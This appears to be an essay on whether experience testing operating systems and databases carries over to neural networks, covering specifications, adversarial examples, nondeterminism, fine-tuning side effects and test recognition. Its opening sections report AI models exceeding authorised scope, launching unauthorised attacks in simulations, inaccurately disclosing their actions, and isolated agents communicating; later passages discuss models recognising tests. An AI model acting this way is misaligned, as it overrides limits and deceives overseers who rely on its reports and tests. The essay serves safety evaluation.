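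Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra studies this kind of risk professionally, though her surprise does not prove that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The investigators had limited evidence because they spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. Without an answer, it is hard to predict from a training plan whether the next model will do something similar.

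OpenAI afterwards built an evaluation modelled on the incident and used it on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the company's most aligned model. Software engineers similarly turn past failures into permanent tests. Such a test can catch the same problem if it returns, but it is less likely to catch a different one. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both claims can be true, because a model may improve in some situations and get worse in others.

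### Tests that stopped a release

Internal tests changed OpenAI's plans for its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model's planned October 2026 release. The model had sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work.

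OpenAI could act on these results without settling whether the model recognised the tests. A clean result would have been ambiguous, because the model might have behaved well only because it was being tested, but misbehaviour was informative either way. The new model also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and comparing two models under the same conditions can reveal a change even when neither score is a good estimate of behaviour in use.

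It is hard for outsiders to judge how strong the evidence was. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the two evaluations. Because the tests led OpenAI to withhold the model, nobody can compare the results with its behaviour in public use, and it is unknown whether the tests prevented harm.

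OpenAI also had not foreseen the problem from the way it trained the model. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. That trade-off is a plausible explanation, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company still planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

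## When comparing neural networks with conventional software works and when it fails

People often answer worries about neural networks by pointing to operating systems, which also surprise their designers and which banks and hospitals use anyway. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can predict everything that a large operating system will do from its design.
2. Testing nevertheless makes operating systems dependable enough for important work.
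3. Nobody can predict everything that a neural network will do from its design either.
4. Unpredictability is therefore no special objection to neural networks, because testing can make them dependable too.

### How far the argument goes

Nobody can predict everything Linux will do, but engineers can answer many specific questions about it by analysis, such as whether a set of locks can cause a deadlock. They can also usually explain a failure afterwards, as AWS did with its October 2025 outage.

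Operating systems are dependable partly because of testing, but also because people have used the same programs for years and fixed what went wrong. *Beliefs that are true for regular software* (Boyd Kane, writing as beyarkay, 2025) lists ideas that hold for ordinary programs but mislead people about AI, including the idea that systems become more reliable with age. In the online discussion that followed, an engineer who maintains factory machines wrote that when a 30-year-old machine stops, they look for a worn switch or a crushed cable, because the code has worked for decades. When a machine installed a month ago stops, the engineer explained, the cause is probably something nobody had tried before. Another reader suspected survivorship bias, since people discard bad programs and only the good ones stay in use long enough to become old. On either explanation, the reliability is that of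 a particular program that changed fairly little while people relied on it.

Neural networks are hard to predict from their design, but in different ways from conventional software. Developers can forecast a network's average loss to within a fraction of a per cent and still be surprised by its abilities and dispositions. When that happens, they have no written steps to check for the cause.

Unpredictability alone doesn't make a system unfit for use, since people use Linux without being able to predict everything it will do. But testing will justify trust in neural networks, as it did for operating systems, only if networks share the properties that make test results a guide to later behaviour. Someone could also accept the comparison and conclude that people trust operating systems too readily.

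### Programs that people can read and repair

The software engineer David Parnas comes close to that view. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he wants computers to run only programs that "can be demonstrated to behave correctly in any situation that might arise". He also wants developers to document where a program applies, and thinks a trustworthy program should warn users who go outside those limits. He has since acknowledged that developers of conventional software rarely know exactly what their products will do.

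Two of Parnas's stories show why he doesn't trust a good record by itself. Around 1964, a student at Carnegie Mellon University built a box that played a guessing game with pennies and consistently beat everyone. It only recorded its opponent's moves and played as if their patterns would repeat, so anyone who knew how it worked could defeat it. In 1967, Parnas examined a thesis on a program that answered questions about drawings. The program worked in its author's demonstration, but Parnas repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. The supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that it hadn't been designed for antagonistic users.

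Parnas accepts that a program may use rules of thumb to choose among answers its specification already allows, or to speed up a search that will in any case find a solution or establish that none exists. By this standard, a neural network could choose which thread an operating system runs next, so long as any ready thread is acceptable. His claim that conventional programs are generally more efficient than neural networks is less convincing now than when he made it, but his argument about trust doesn't depend on it. That argument's weakness is that it would also rule out most of the software people depend on.

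In *Learning Machine Learning*, Lewis and Denning (2018) consider a neural network quite reliable on inputs from its training set, but they see no way to know that its response to a new input won't cause a disaster. They compare reading the weights to looking for someone's motives by scanning the connections in their brain. In their view, we can only experiment on new inputs and build trust slowly. Researchers have since read complete algorithms out of very small networks, so the weights aren't always incomprehensible, but experiment is still the main source of evidence for large models.

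### Training data as source code, weights as a binary

Other writers keep the comparison but look for the network's equivalent of source code. Andrej Karpathy's *Software 2.0* (2017) treats the training data and architecture as the source code, which training compiles into the finished network. Programming is then mostly collecting and cleaning examples. If a network fails in a rare case, its developers add more examples of that case.

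The analogy between training data and source code describes the work well, but a modern training set, unlike source code, is too large for a developer to read. FineWeb, a popular collection of web text, has about 11 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute about 85,000 years. Even reading all of it would not show what the network will do, because that depends on how training combines the examples. A compiler, by contrast, has to preserve the meaning of each statement.

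Karpathy also lists ways in which networks are more predictable than ordinary programs. Each pass through a typical network takes the same number of operations and the same amount of memory, so a pass can't run forever or gradually use up the machine's memory. This helps with capacity planning, but it applies only to a single pass. A chatbot makes one pass for each token it writes, and an agent may run for hours. Among the drawbacks of networks, he expects that developers will often have to choose between a 90 per cent accurate model that they understand and a 99 per cent accurate one that they don't.

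In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compares a neural network's weights to a compiled binary, the form of a program that a processor runs and people find hard to read. He compares the architecture to the machine that runs the binary, and the network's internal activity to the program's memory. Programs, like networks, can have an enormous number of possible inputs, but people who reverse-engineer binaries don't have to try them all, because the code is a finite description of what happens on every input. They have eventually understood even compiled operating systems. This gives Olah hope that networks can be understood too, though he warns that it will be at least as hard as understanding a large program.

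Olah himself points out in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that ordinary developers go from a goal to source code and then to a binary, whereas training goes straight from the objective to the weights, with nothing like source code in between. Someone reverse-engineering an operating system's binary is therefore recovering a structure that people once wrote down. Most bytes in the operating system's memory also represent one thing, whereas many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah considers it essential to find parts with separate meanings, and considers a modular structure helpful but not necessary.

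Some people deny that a trained network is software. They compare it to a photograph, which a camera's software produces, but nobody writes tests for a photograph or treats a bad one as a bug. The Clean Code Blog (2017) presents the opposite view, that every program is a network of states and transitions, "even if the program is a neural net". On that view, programmers who write their tests before their code are listing the transitions they want. This is formally correct, but listing transitions is practical only when a programmer has defined a manageable number of states. It doesn't work for the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens.

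Kane lists four more beliefs that he thinks hold for ordinary software but not for AI: vulnerabilities come from mistakes in the code, careful reading will find them, a repaired bug stays repaired, and developers who start from a specification can meet it. One reader disputed that any of the four holds for ordinary software, and another called at least the last two plainly wrong. Between them, they pointed out that people can't find some faults in concurrent code just by reading it, and that repaired bugs return so often that programmers write permanent tests for them. Kane had conceded in a footnote that his claims don't hold for distributed systems, parallel code and complicated interactions with people. A third reader replied that this describes most software written for at least a decade. The readers are right that the contrast is too sharp, so it is better to compare the two kinds of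 system one property at a time.

### A specification and separate parts

A tester needs to know what counts as a failure. Jepsen could refute a database's guarantee with one record of results, because the guarantee was precise. Linux has no complete specification, but Lozi and colleagues could still test the rule that no core should stay idle for long while a thread waits.

Some of the tasks given to language models have a precise definition of success, and others don't. A sum has one right answer, and a program either sorts a list correctly or doesn't, but nobody has a comparable definition of harmless advice. When a conventional program can check the answer, nobody has to trust the network. For example, multiplying two proposed factors of a large number shows whether they are right, and a proof checker can test a proposed proof. Using a network to propose answers and a program to check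 them resembles the kind of search that Parnas accepts.

A tester also learns more from each test when a system's parts have stated interfaces, which are written rules for what each part accepts and returns. Programmers can test a part against its rules and replace it without examining everything else. The rules never cover every interaction. Those for the overheating server and the load balancer that kept sending it work did not include the temperature of the room.

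A network's layers pass numbers to one another, but nobody specified what those numbers should mean. According to Karpathy, one benefit of neural networks is that developers can join two separately trained networks and train them further as one. The combined network may work better, but the further training changes both original networks, so developers can learn little about the combination from earlier tests of each.

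In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summarised the practical consequences as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, which usually rise together. If the team drops the number of rooms and retrains, the model will put more weight on floor area, so removing one input changes the effect of another, apparently separate one. The problem spreads when one team builds a model to correct the mistakes of another team's model. Improving the original model can then make the combined system worse, because the correction was fitted to the old mistakes.

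The systems around a network can still have ordinary interfaces. When a model requests a money transfer from a payment program, it sends a message in a fixed format, and the program can reject it.

### Similar inputs with different results

Testers use the results from the inputs they try to predict how a system will behave on the rest. These predictions can be wrong for conventional software, as the program that fails only for passengers aged 37 shows, but someone reading the code can look for such exceptions.

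An attacker can make a neural network label an image differently by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Small visible changes can also work. In one well-known experiment, a few squares of tape made a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues partly explained why small, deliberate changes to an input can greatly change a network's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, every weight has size w, and each input may change by at most ε. If the changes go up and down at random, their effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about εw√n. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the score the same way, which moves it by εwn, or √n times as far. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so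 the attacker can move the score nearly 400 times as far as random changes typically would. Real networks are not simple sums, but for small changes to the input, many behave enough like one for the argument to apply.

Random changes to the input can also cause failures. Researchers tested the part of Baidu's Apollo self-driving software that finds obstacles in laser-scanner readings, using data from its training set. When they added ten random points outside the driving area, the system missed an obstacle on the road in 27 of 1,000 tests. In 24 of those 27 cases, a single added point was enough, though each reading normally contained more than 100,000 points. A network may therefore be less reliable near its training data than Lewis and Denning suggested.

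Most small changes to an input are harmless, as they were in 973 of the 1,000 Apollo tests. For small networks, verifiers can prove that no change within a set limit alters the label the network gives a particular image. For larger networks, nobody can list all the harmful changes, and an attacker may find them faster than a tester does.

### Replaying a run

Engineers can replay a distributed database's failed runs in a simulator. Language models seem harder to replay because they usually choose among likely tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token and so give the same answer to the same prompt.

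Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. They asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

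The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software arranges the sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service. When two tokens are almost equally likely, even a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from that token.

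Horace He and colleagues rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the originals. Developers can therefore make models repeatable if they accept slower speeds. To replay an agent's run, they also need to record everything it received from outside, such as web pages and the output of other programs.

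But replay is less useful for a network. A database engineer can step through a replayed failure, find the faulty instruction, change it and rerun the same ordering. Someone who replays a network's mistake can inspect its internal activity, but usually finds no single instruction to change.

### Keeping a repair local

Repairs to conventional software are often local, but not always. One small change to seL4, for example, took a person-year to re-verify. Even so, a programmer can use the code to find which other parts call the changed part and leave the rest alone.

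Fine-tuning changes weights that the network also uses for other purposes. K(x, x′), defined earlier, measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the output on another input x. A repair trained on x′ is local only if K(x, x′) is close to zero for every input x whose output the developers want to preserve. K(x, x′) must also be large when x is a rewording of x′, or the model will learn the right answer only for that exact prompt. A lookup table would keep every repair local, but it couldn't generalise to inputs outside the table. A network can generalise because training on one input changes its outputs on others, which is also why repairs spread.

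Training a neural network on one subject can change its behaviour on very different ones. For example, training models on insecure code changed how they answered questions unrelated to programming. Developers can limit this by penalising changes to answers on other subjects, as in an experiment that trained models on bad medical advice. But they have to know which subjects to protect, and a penalty based on the examples they thought of may not prevent changes elsewhere.

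### Independent copies and honest tests

Databases keep several copies of data because machines tend to break at different times. If each of three machines is down 1 per cent of the time, independently, all three will be down together only a millionth of the time. This calculation covers hardware faults but not software bugs, which every copy shares. Conventional software and neural networks both have this weakness. One malicious video could exploit a bug in every unpatched copy of FFmpeg, and a prompt that defeats one copy of a language model will probably work on the others.

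Taking the majority answer from several copies of a model has the same drawback as voting among separately written programs, because a question that one copy gets wrong is probably hard for the others too. Copies can also influence one another, as the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did.

Testers normally assume that a program will behave the same way in a test as in real use, but there are exceptions. Attaching a debugging tool can change a program's timing enough to make a fault disappear. Volkswagen was found in 2015 to have sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Programmers wrote that behaviour deliberately, so the instructions for it were in the code. Some language models can also recognise tests, although nobody wrote instructions for this, and more testing may not reveal whether they behave differently as a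 result.

### The conditions compared

In the table, the last column refers to large language models. Smaller networks with a narrow task often do better.

| Condition | Operating system | Distributed database | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There is a specification to test against | In full for seL4, in part for Linux | Yes, for guarantees about stored data | For some tasks, such as arithmetic, but not for harmlessness |
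| Parts have stated interfaces | Yes, though they also affect one another through timing | Yes, though they also affect one another through load | Not inside the weights, but the tools around them can |
| Similar inputs give similar results | Usually, with exceptions that someone might find in the code | Usually, except in rare orderings of events | Usually, with exceptions nobody can list |
| Repairs stay local | Often, and engineers can trace what a change might affect | Often, and a simulator helps to check | Not reliably, and nobody can trace all the effects |
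| Engineers can replay a run | With difficulty when several cores are involved | Yes, in a simulator | Yes, with slower arithmetic and a record of outside inputs |
| Copies fail independently | For hardware faults but not for bugs | For hardware faults but not for bugs | For hardware faults but not for errors in the weights |
| The system does not respond to being tested | Yes, apart from effects of timing, unless someone programmed it to | Yes, apart from effects of timing, unless someone programmed it to | Doubtful for models that recognise tests |

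Shared faults are no worse a problem for neural networks than for conventional software, and engineers have largely solved the problem of replay. The most important differences are in the specification, how far the effects of a repair spread, and how the system reacts to tests, and these make one another worse. If a repair can have effects anywhere, testers need to check everything again, and without a full specification they may not know what to check for.

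### Repairing a database and repairing a model

Suppose a payments database sometimes charges a customer twice. A client sends a payment, the reply gets lost, and the client sends the payment again. The specification clearly requires the database to apply each payment exactly once. Engineers reproduce the lost reply in a simulator and see the second charge. They give every payment an identification number and change the code to ignore any payment whose number it has already processed.

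The engineers can now replay the same loss and confirm that the customer pays once. They can find every piece of code that handles payments and try thousands of other orderings. They keep the failed run as a permanent test. The repair might still be wrong. At Amazon, a model checker rejected a fix that a team had already reviewed. In this case, if two servers check a number at the same moment, both may find it unused. The list of old numbers also takes up space, and checking it takes time, which could matter under heavy load. But the engineers can name these risks because they know what they changed.

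Suppose a company's chatbot sometimes promises refunds that its policy doesn't allow. The developers write 500 conversations in which the chatbot politely declines such refunds, and fine-tune the model on them. They then replay a conversation in which it had made a false promise, and it declines, which shows that the repair works for that one prompt. If they try 300 new requests of the same kind and see no false promises, the failure rate for such requests is probably below about 1 per cent.

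The model may also have become less willing to grant refunds that customers are entitled to, or to help with complaints in general. These changes are easy to imagine, so the developers can test for them. They can't list the other changes by looking at the weights, so they have to rerun all their old tests, which cover only what someone thought of earlier. A customer might also get round the new behaviour by describing the refund as a discount on a future order. The developers would then have to add more examples and repeat the process.

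Engineers could instead move the decision about payment out of the model. The chatbot would only pass on a request, and a conventional program would check the purchase date and the policy before paying. Engineers could specify, test and repair that program in the usual way. The chatbot might still make a false promise, which could annoy customers or create a legal problem, but it could not make an improper payment. Experience with conventional software can therefore be a better or worse guide depending on which part of a system makes the decision.

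### Uses that the comparison supports

Experience with conventional systems is a good guide to how components fail in combination. Rushby's warning that components can pass every check and still fail together also applies to language models. A company might test one model that writes code and another that reviews it, and find both satisfactory. But if the reviewer tends to miss the kinds of mistakes the writer makes, the pair will be less reliable than the company would expect from the separate tests.

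The comparison also works well for failures under load. A language-model service has servers, queues and timeouts, and can have metastable failures like any other service. Agents may make these failures more likely. If an agent tries a failed task up to four times, and the software it uses sends each request up to four times, one task can produce 16 requests when the service is already overloaded. Engineers can analyse this without knowing anything about the weights, but they need to measure response times, which vary with the length of the answer.

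Operating systems also offer a useful precedent for confinement. The seL4 proof makes no assumptions about how ordinary programs behave, so if its other assumptions hold, the kernel limits what a neural network can reach even if nobody can predict what the network will do. This protection covers only the access that the kernel controls. A confined model could still persuade a person to act for it, and any mistakes people made in setting the permissions would remain. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents in July 2026, but many of them found a way to communicate.

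### Uses that it does not support

A service record is evidence only about a particular system as it was used, so the long service of operating systems is not evidence that a particular language model will be dependable. A growing number of repairs is also not good evidence of progress. Littlewood and Strigini doubted such evidence even for conventional software, and there is more reason to doubt it where one repair can alter unrelated behaviour.

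Comparing neural networks with conventional software is most misleading when a network might have a disposition that appears only outside tests. A thousand clean runs of a database under realistic conditions are evidence of how it will behave in the next thousand. The same number of clean runs is much weaker evidence if the system can distinguish tests from real use, and the history of operating systems offers no way to correct for this.

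The comparison can also mislead people about new versions. Newer language models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but that improvement came largely from training new models, while an old program improves mainly because people keep most of it and repair the rest. When Linux developers changed the rule for choosing which thread to run next in 2023, they kept a great deal of code that people had used for years. A newly trained model can have its predecessor's name and a similar training recipe but none of the same weights, so developers have to establish again how it behaves.
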